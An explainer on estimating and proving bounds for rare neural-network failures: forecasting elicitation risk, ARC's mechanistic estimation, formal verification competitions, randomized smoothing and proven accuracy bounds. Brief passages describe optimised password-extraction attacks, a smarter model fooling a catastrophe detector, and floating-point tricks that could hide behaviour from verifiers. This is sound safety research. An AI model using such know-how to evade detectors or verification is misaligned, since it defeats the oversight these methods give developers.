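Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth worst has one of 10⁻⁶. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. For simplicity, the forecast below uses only these two points:

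| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have produced no failures. Yet the forecast is that a deployment with a million queries will include one that produces a failure about once in 15 attempts. The risk can also add up when no single query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

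Anthropic tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

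Anthropic checked forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast requires running the larger number of queries. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries a day would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. Most of the experiments also tracked the probability of one specific harmful answer, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Angell and colleagues suggest instead using their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any answer the judge labels harmful.

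Anthropic assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum show that an accurate forecast also requires that the tail of the score distribution follow a straight line on the logarithmic scale and that the test be large enough to reach the part where it does. The forecast is too high if the tail thins out faster than a straight line, as a normal distribution's does, and too low if it thins out more slowly.

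Schwarzer and Niekum find that the method inherently tends to overestimate failure rates in typical cases, which is the safer direction. It can dangerously underestimate them when a rare kind of input has a high failure rate. They demonstrate this with a program that must cross a small grid. About 0.15% of the grids are full of traps, and the rest have none. A test on 100 grids has an 86% chance of including no traps, while a deployment on 2,000 has a 95% chance of including some. If the test includes no traps, its ten highest scores all come from trap-free grids, so a line through those scores contains no information about traps.

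In one illustration, a forecast was also too low for a language model that had to keep a password secret. The forecast, based on ordinary attempts to extract the password, gave the worst prompt a 35% chance of success. The worst prompt in the larger set, which included rare, specially optimised attacks, had a 93% chance.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. For a language model with 0.6 billion weights, this reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. It also made the password much harder to extract. But the training data already included the rare attacks, so we don't yet know whether the approach works for rare failures that arise naturally.

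### Deducing the probability from the weights

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes the more ambitious proposal of calculating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure. It assumes a "catastrophe detector", a program that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose an analysis of the detector shows that it labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. Suppose also that each condition holds with probability one in a million, and that an analysis of the model shows they are independent. The probability of a catastrophic label is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million.

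The estimate depends almost entirely on the conditions being independent. If some hidden connection between them raised the true probability to 10⁻⁹, the estimate would be a billion times too low. Three million samples would almost certainly contain no alarm to reveal the mistake, so the analysis of the model has to be right.

ARC imagines an algorithm doing this analysis, rather than people reading the weights. The algorithm would calculate the estimate from an explanation in a formal language, which might be as long as the list of weights and just as incomprehensible.

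### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, states how good these estimates should be. For every type of network there should be an estimation algorithm, and for every network of that type an explanation no longer than roughly the list of its weights. Given the explanation, the algorithm estimates the network's average output and has to meet these requirements for every N:

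- It takes about as long as running the network on N random inputs.
- Its squared error is at most σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the network's output. This is the expected squared error of an average over N random samples.
- It deduces the answer from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs it has tried are representative.

ARC has no formal definition of the last requirement but illustrates it with an example. A network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of zero. An algorithm runs the network on 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A deductive algorithm estimates 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. It may estimate 1 only if the explanation provides such a reason.

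The conjecture as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC gives the network an additional input, the context, and requires the algorithm to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts. This closes the loophole because a short explanation cannot contain a separate answer for each context.

ARC believes the conjecture because a large deviation from chance should have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, when a rough analysis predicts 50%. Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output. The explanation can include this fact, and the algorithm can then try all 1,024 combinations of those ten bits.

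An algorithm that only matched the accuracy of sampling would not help with rare failures. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000 samples, the variance is about 10⁻⁶, so the permitted error is √(10⁻⁶/10⁴) = 10⁻⁵. This is ten times the probability itself, so an algorithm that always answered zero would meet the requirement. ARC replies that matching sampling is only the standard for the hardest cases. It expects an algorithm that does as well as sampling on every network to do much better on trained ones, because they have a lot of structure to exploit. That expectation is not part of the conjecture, and nobody has proved it.

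### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best-developed method of this kind is *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a probability distribution. They include the mean, the variance, the covariance between two variables, and higher-order versions that describe how three or more variables depend on one another. The method starts with the input's cumulants and approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. The mean of the last layer is the estimate.

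A single neuron shows how to calculate an average output without running the network. Suppose it computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs from a standard normal distribution, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so the neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, which depend on the same inputs, and the total is only approximately normal. Higher-order cumulants correct for this, but their number grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 ordered pairs and about 16.8 million ordered triples.

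In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* showed that cumulant propagation can be faster than sampling for multilayer perceptrons (plain layers of neurons without attention) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. For a fixed number of layers and n neurons per layer, it reaches the same level of error in less time, by a factor proportional to n. This result holds for sufficiently wide networks and on average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee anything about any particular network.

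ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the FLOPs for the same error. It did even better on rare events. With about as many FLOPs as N samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%. If N is a million, that is a probability of 10⁻⁸, and plain sampling would have only a 1% chance of seeing the event at all. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware.

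### What stands in the way

The problem remains unsolved for trained networks. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are close to normally distributed, so it can ignore most of the higher-order cumulants. Training can make a few specific ones important, and the algorithm has to identify them. ARC plans to build up the explanation during training, updating it with every change to the weights. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and this updating to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained.

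There might also be a good explanation that no one can find. ARC raises this objection itself and answers with a stronger conjecture, also unproved, that for any process that trains a network, another can find an adequate explanation in a similar amount of time. Finding the explanation would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC also doesn't require the algorithm to check that the explanation is true. It argues that this is acceptable if the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness in training. For example, a training process might try many sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The process that builds the explanation could detect and report the high average, but no short argument could prove it. Such an estimate is therefore not a proven bound, even though it comes from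 the weights.

This approach also assumes a reliable catastrophe detector. ARC suggests building one from a group of language models that investigate each output, but concedes that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Even a precise estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would then underestimate how often catastrophes occur. ARC believes its wider research can solve this problem too, but treats it separately from the work on sampling.

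ARC pursues the approach despite these obstacles partly because a deduced estimate could also be used in training. A developer who can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's weights can adjust the weights to lower that estimate, without finding an input that triggers the catastrophe. So far, ARC has used its estimates to train one small network to imitate another, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

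## Proving that no input in a region fails

*Formal verification* tries to prove the worst-case claim that no input in a stated region S makes the network violate the specification. It does not require finding a failure by sampling or estimating how rare failures are. The region can contain infinitely many inputs because the proof uses the network's weights to cover whole sets of inputs at once.

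A program that does this is called a verifier. It needs a network, a region and a property that the output must have. For an image classifier, the region might be every image whose colour values differ from those of one photograph by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the property might be that "stop sign" still gets the highest score. The verifier returns one of three answers:

- *Proven:* every input in the region has the property.
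- *Counterexample:* here is an input in the region that violates it. Anyone can check this by running the network once.
- *Undecided:* the verifier ran out of time, or its bounds were too loose.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier *sound* if every claim it reports as proven is true, and *complete* if it proves every true claim. A verifier that always answers "undecided" is sound but proves nothing.

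### Bounding a network with two neurons

Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is the absolute value of x, so y is never above 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove the weaker claim that y is at most 1.5.

*Interval bound propagation* tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound of 2 is valid but too loose to prove the claim. It allows for both neurons outputting 1 at once, which can't happen because one outputs 1 only when x = 1 and the other only when x = −1. The method takes about as much computation as two forward passes, but in a deep network each layer starts from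 the previous layer's loose intervals, so the looseness tends to compound.

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU curve at l and u. With l = −1 and u = 1, the first neuron is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at most (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and the sum is at most 1, which proves the claim.

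Linear relaxation is not always exact. On the same inputs, y′ = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) rises to a maximum of 0.5 and stays there. The relaxation bounds the first neuron above by (x + 1)/2 and the second below by (x − 0.5)/2, which proves only that y′ is at most 0.75. No other choice of α gives a better bound.

*Branch-and-bound* closes such gaps by splitting the region:

1. Compute a bound for the region. If it proves the claim there, this region is finished.
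2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample. If there is one, the claim is false.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and treat each part separately.
4. Stop when every part is proven, or when time runs out.

Splitting at x = 0 settles both examples. In the first, one of the two neurons is off in each half, so intervals alone now give the true maximum of 1. In the second, both neurons are off in the left half. In the right half, ReLU(x) is x and the other neuron is at least x − 0.5, so linear relaxation gives 0.5.

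| Upper bound | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Intervals, split at 0 | Linear relaxation, split at 0 | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Cutting every input range in half produces 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons instead, considering each neuron's on and off states separately. They only need to split "unstable" neurons, whose input can be either positive or negative within the region. Once every neuron's state is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function and its maximum is easy to compute, so branch-and-bound always reaches an answer given exact arithmetic and enough time. But k unstable neurons produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

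### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network can add up such neurons to count the failed conditions. An input such as a = 0.5 stands for neither true nor false. A second output can detect such inputs because, between 0 and 1, ReLU(a)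 − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only at the two endpoints. A verifier that looks for an input made up only of 0s and 1s with no failed conditions is therefore solving the puzzle.

The theorem implies that, unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm, any sound and complete verifier will be slow on some networks. It doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Interval bounds are quick to compute on every network, but they leave some true claims undecided. Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove.

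Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. In one set of problems from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), a program rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable neurons, which makes them harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also describes 100 networks built directly from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Although 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations, four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles, with a limit of about 100 seconds each.

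### The aircraft networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five inputs that describe the two aircraft's positions and movements, and produces five scores, one for each possible piece of advice. One property to be proved is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

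If all 300 neurons were unstable, there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth had limited earlier solvers, and that Reluplex avoids much of it by splitting lazily. Reluplex first looks for values that satisfy the network's linear equations, even if some neurons' outputs don't match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs aren't enough. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to image networks, notes that many neurons never need splitting. With Reluplex, Katz and colleagues could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

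The standard set of ACAS Xu problems checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Early verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the overall winner often took about two seconds. The winner proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean that the network gives dangerous advice, because a property can be stricter than safety requires.

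### What current verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track of the 2026 competition. It proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues. Its 2025 total was 2,575, on a smaller set of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

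Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108 problems. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

The winner's results differ greatly between sets of problems:

| Problems | Weights per network | Inputs | Proven | Refuted | Unsolved |
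|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

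The overall share of 94% depends on the mix of problems. Sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the problems, and without them the share is 91%. Several sets also exclude problems that a basic method can already solve, so the figure is a poor guide to how often verification would succeed on a network chosen at random.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about that network. The winner proved all 18 claims about VGG16, the largest network, but some of those claims covered changes to only a single pixel. More than a third of the claims about the vision transformers remain unsolved, although these networks have about 2,000 times fewer weights.

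Transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, then applies an exponential function to compute the attention weights. Splitting a ReLU neuron into cases gives two exactly linear pieces. The operations in attention are curved and remain curved on each piece, so splitting tightens their bounds without making them exact.

The transformers in the competition are also simplified. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each claim covers changes of at most 1/255 to each colour value. Another verifier, ACT, reported proving all 200 claims, but Ladner and colleagues warn that unsound answers may go undetected on this set, because its designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. ACT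 gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

None of the sets described covers a full language model. For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that takes this list as input.

### Certified accuracy

Research on image classifiers often reports *certified accuracy*, the share of images in a labelled sample that pass two tests. The network must classify the image correctly, and a verifier must prove that the network gives the same answer for every input in a small region around that image.

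The figure combines two kinds of guarantee. Each proof is a worst-case guarantee about one region, but the percentage is an average over a sample. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for recent networks trained to be easy to certify, each tested on 10,000 images:

| Images | Largest change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
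| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 types of object) | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

If the test images are a random sample, the usual 95% interval for the first network's certified accuracy is about 65.1% to 67.0%. That interval accounts for the choice of images but not for the undecided cases. The network may also be robust on some of those, so the share of test images on which it is robust lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wide network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust than the first, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

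A certified accuracy of 66% means that the network has been proved right throughout the regions around 66% of the test images, not on 66% of all images. A change of up to 2/255 allows at most five possible levels for each of 3,072 colour values, so the regions around all 10,000 test images contain fewer than one in 10⁵²⁰⁰ of the possible images. A new photograph will almost never fall inside one of these regions. An operator can run the verifier on the new photograph, but without a label this proves only that similar images get the same answer, not that the answer is correct.

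Certified accuracy also differs from accuracy under attack. A failed attack may have missed a counterexample, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. The CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues trained to resist attacks at 8/255 classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly. The certified network in the table, at the same size of change, classifies only 57.7% correctly. At present, making a network provable at this size of change greatly reduces its accuracy on ordinary images.

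### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) takes a different approach that never examines the weights, so it works for networks of any size. It replaces the original network with a *smoothed classifier*. To classify an image x, this classifier makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise to every colour value in each copy, runs the original network on them, and returns the most common answer.

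Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the original network gives answer A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The theorem states that the smoothed classifier also answers A for every image within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

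The proof uses the least favourable network with the same p, which answers A on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. Moving the image a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of A from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability falls to one half exactly when r = R. For any other network with the same p, it falls no faster.

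Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the answer A. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit for p is the value at which such a result would have a probability of 0.001:

p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so p ≈ 0.999931.

When Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.9. For a CIFAR-10 image, that radius covers changing any three colour values by up to their full range, or all 3,072 values by up to about 8.8/255 each.

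The theorem is certain, but it relies on a confidence interval, so the result is a sampled guarantee, although papers call it a certificate. If testers certify 10,000 images this way, up to ten certificates may be false on average. To have a 99.9% probability that all 10,000 are true, testers can compute each one at 99.99999% confidence, which shrinks the radius only from 1.9 to 1.8.

The radius grows slowly with more tests, reaching 2.2 when a million noisy copies all get the same answer. Disagreement affects it more. If 1% of 100,000 copies get a different answer, the radius falls to about 1.15.

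Passed tests normally can't establish a claim about every input in a region. They can here because the claim is about the smoothed classifier. Averaging over noise limits how quickly that classifier's answer can change, whatever the original network does. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the original network used on its own. In deployment, an operator also has to run the network on many noisy copies of each image, and accept a small chance that the majority answer in this finite sample differs from the smoothed classifier's answer.

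### When the computer rounds differently from the proof

Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the networks they check run in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Suppose part of a network adds 100,000,000 to an input x between 0 and 1, subtracts 100,000,000, and then subtracts the result from x. In exact arithmetic the answer is always 0. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the sum rounds back to 100,000,000, so the answer is x. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that this part never affects the output, even though the network's designer could use it to secretly change the network's behavior.

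In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors can be exploited. For an already trained network, their search efficiently found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness results. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the 2025 competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one in a million. With the tolerance, incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for one verifier and from 55 to 437 for another.

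A property may hold exactly but fail under slightly looser limits, so a tolerance can make both a proof and a counterexample look correct. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the region. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that reported it still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another verifier that reported a proof.

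One remedy is to prove that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than twice the largest rounding error in any score. The same margin keeps an enumeration valid when the network moves to another machine. Another remedy is to include rounding in the bounds. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a program written in C, so the proof covers the arithmetic the program actually performs. Its test problems include full networks with up to 170,000 weights.

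Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Some of these answers were real counterexamples reported in an invalid form. A false claim of proof is harder to catch, because somebody must find a counterexample or already know the right answer. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

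### When the region misses the inputs that matter

A correct proof may still cover too small a region. In one set of 100 competition problems about a robot's camera, the winner solved 99. But each region covers only camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, so a robot driving across a room would leave it almost immediately.

For text, even describing the region is difficult. The designers of the sentence classifiers wanted to cover every rewording of a sentence. They generated some rewordings, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and used the smallest box containing them all as the region. Rewordings they didn't generate may lie outside the box. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be something no user could type.

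Networks that control machines are often better suited to proof, because a few physical quantities describe every situation they can encounter. One set of problems consists of twelve claims that a safety check for a control system works in every state within stated limits, where two to six quantities describe the state. The winner proved six of the claims and refuted the other six. But these proofs rely on a model of how the machine moves. In a related set about a drone, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's physics, so an error in it could invalidate the conclusion for the real drone.

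### When the claim is false

Many universal claims about trained networks are false. In 2026, verifiers refuted all 50 claims in a set stating that ACAS Xu outputs are monotonic, meaning roughly that moving an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. They also refuted 61% of the claims about sentence classifiers, even though the developers had trained those networks to resist the kind of change the claims covered.

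A counterexample is useful to a developer who can fix the fault or restrict the network to a smaller region, but it doesn't show how common failures are. A verifier could disprove the claim that an average Max-of-4 network is always right by returning one of its roughly 13,000 failing inputs. It could also return just one failing input if the network failed on half of all inputs.

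## Proving a lower bound on average accuracy

Although an average Max-of-4 network gets some inputs wrong, it may still be possible to prove a weaker claim, such as "accuracy is at least 95%". Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy for all 151 of their networks, using far less computation than it takes to run every input.

### A theorem and a computation

Each proof combines a computation on one network's weights with a theorem that, for any network with the same architecture, the computation never gives a number higher than that network's true accuracy. People have to prove the theorem only once.

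To save time, the computation sorts the inputs into groups and considers only the worst case in each. If the network would be right in that case, the whole group counts as correct. Otherwise it all counts as wrong, although the network may get most of its inputs right.

To bound the worst case, the computation can take the worst value of each quantity separately, as in interval bounds, even if no single input produces all of these values. This makes the bound looser but keeps it valid.

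Choosing good groups requires some idea of how the network works. Researchers get this from mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of the algorithm a network has learned. A mistake at this stage can make the bound loose but not false, because the theorem holds for any weights. Gross and colleagues compare their method to ablation, a common way to test an explanation of a network. In an ablation, researchers replace the parts the explanation treats as unimportant, for example with zeros or average values, and check whether the network still performs well. The proofs in effect replace those parts with the worst values they could take.

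The computing costs given below cover only the final computation. They leave out the work of understanding the network and designing the proof.

### How the network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues studied one network in detail and then confirmed the main findings on all 151. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24 on average. Attention shares are proportional to the exponential of these scores, so each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share by e^1.24, or about 3.4. The last number in the sequence, which supplies the query, has little effect on this pattern.

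The network then copies what it attends to. If a number above about 6 received all the attention, the network would give that number the highest output score, with an average lead of 21.7 over the other answers.

These averages roughly show when the network succeeds. For the sequence 10, 49, 20, 50, the number 50 receives about 77% of the attention and 49 receives nearly all the rest, so 50 outscores 49 by about 0.55 × 21.7, or 12. For 49, 49, 49, 50, the three copies of 49 together receive 47% of the attention, and the lead shrinks to about 1.5. The last number also affects the output scores directly, without passing through attention. These effects average about 2.5 in size, so they could reverse a lead of 1.5. Sequences with several numbers just below the largest are therefore among the hardest for the network.

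### The cubic proof

The best of the short proofs takes time proportional to the cube of the number of possible values, here 64³, however long the sequence is. (It also grows with the square of the sequence length, which matters much less.)

In the sequence 20, 35, 60, 50, the largest number is 60, the last is 50, and the remaining numbers, 20 and 35, are called fillers. A *pure sequence* has at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and a single filler value, which may repeat. The two pure sequences corresponding to this example are 20, 20, 60, 50 and 35, 35, 60, 50. Roughly, the theorem is that if the network is right on both of these in every order of the first three numbers, it is also right on the original sequence.

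To see why, pick any wrong answer and define the gap as its score minus the score of the right answer, 60. The network is correct if the gap is negative for every wrong answer. Leaving aside the effects of position, attention contributes a weighted average to the gap:

gap = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the exponential of a number's attention score, and vᵢ measures how strongly that number favours the wrong answer over the right one. Let C and D be the parts of the numerator and denominator that come from 60 and 50. The three sequences then have these gaps:

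- Fillers 20 and 20: (C + 2w₂₀v₂₀) / (D + 2w₂₀)
- Fillers 35 and 35: (C + 2w₃₅v₃₅) / (D + 2w₃₅)
- Fillers 20 and 35: (C + w₂₀v₂₀ + w₃₅v₃₅) / (D + w₂₀ + w₃₅)

The mixed sequence's numerator and denominator are each the average of their counterparts in the two pure sequences. Since the denominators are positive, the mixed gap lies between the two pure gaps. The direct effect of the last number is the same in all three sequences, so adding it preserves this ordering. If both pure gaps are negative, the mixed gap is negative too. The same argument works for any number of fillers, and Gross and colleagues describe it as a kind of convexity.

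Positions complicate this because they slightly affect both attention and the output scores. For attention, Gross and colleagues prove that checking two orders is enough, one where the fillers take the positions that attract the most attention and one where they take those that attract the least. For the output scores, the computation adds the most harmful contribution any single position could make if it received all the attention.

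Another shortcut avoids checking every wrong answer in every case. It uses the most harmful wrong answer separately for each number in the sequence and for the direct effect of the last number. The most harmful answer may be 12 for one number and 40 for another, so the resulting worst case may be one that no single wrong answer could produce.

The computation counts correct inputs as follows:

1. Choose a largest number, a last number and the number of fillers.
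2. Test the pure sequence for each possible filler value, under the worst-case assumptions above. Let n be the number of values that pass.
3. Every combination of passing values is then correct, wherever the fillers stand. With f fillers, this gives nᶠ combinations for each way of placing them.
4. Repeat for all choices in step 1, add up the counts and divide by 64⁴.

Suppose the largest number is 60, the last is 50 and there are two fillers. Each filler can take any of 60 values, from 0 to 59, and the two can occupy three pairs of positions. If all 60 values pass, the proof certifies 3 × 60² = 10,800 sequences. If only the value 59 fails, the count falls to 3 × 59² = 10,443. The other 357 sequences all contain a 59 and count as wrong, even if the network gets most of them right.

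The cubic proof tests about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million inputs. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) FLOPs, roughly 33,000 times fewer than enumeration. Part of this saving comes from storing and reusing intermediate results, which enumeration could also do. Compared with an enumeration that did so, the proof would take about 300 times fewer FLOPs.

The proven bound averages 95.3% across the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Their true accuracy averages 99.92%. The proof therefore counts about 790,000 inputs per network as wrong, although the network answers more than 98% of them correctly.

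### Longer sequences

The cubic proof becomes more useful as sequences get longer, because the compute it needs grows slowly while the compute needed for enumeration grows very quickly. Gross and colleagues applied the same proof strategies to 604 more networks and obtained the cubic bounds for K = 5, 10 and 20 in under two minutes. They estimated the true accuracies at these lengths by sampling.

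| K | True accuracy | Proven bound | FLOPs for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| 5 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 2²⁸ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 2²⁹ |

For another set of networks, with K = 10 and numbers from 0 to 127, the bound was 88.2% at 2³¹ FLOPs.

Part of the decline comes from how sequences are counted in the proof. If one of 60 filler values fails its test, a group loses every sequence that contains that value. That is about 3% of the sequences in a group with two fillers and about 26%, or 1 − (59/60)¹⁸, in a group with 18.

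### Cheaper proofs with weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues also designed 100 "sub-cubic" proofs, which avoid going through every combination of largest number, last number and filler. They group together all fillers that are at least some distance g below the largest number. They then assume that the fillers draw the most attention and do the most harm that any number in the group could, even if no single number would do both.

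This works because attention falls quickly with distance. In the network studied in detail, a filler could typically add up to about 43 to a wrong answer's lead if it received as much attention as the largest number. Because it receives less, it can typically add only up to about 13 at a distance of 1, 1.1 at a distance of 3, and 0.3 at a distance of 4. The largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7, so the exact value of a distant filler hardly matters.

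The proof counts sequences with a filler closer than g as wrong, and these make up about 6.9% of all sequences for that network. The distance g can differ from group to group and is usually between 1 and 5. The proof only has to check that a chosen distance works, so the time spent finding it doesn't count towards the proof's length. The simplest search takes longer than enumeration, although Gross and colleagues expect that it would be easy to speed up.

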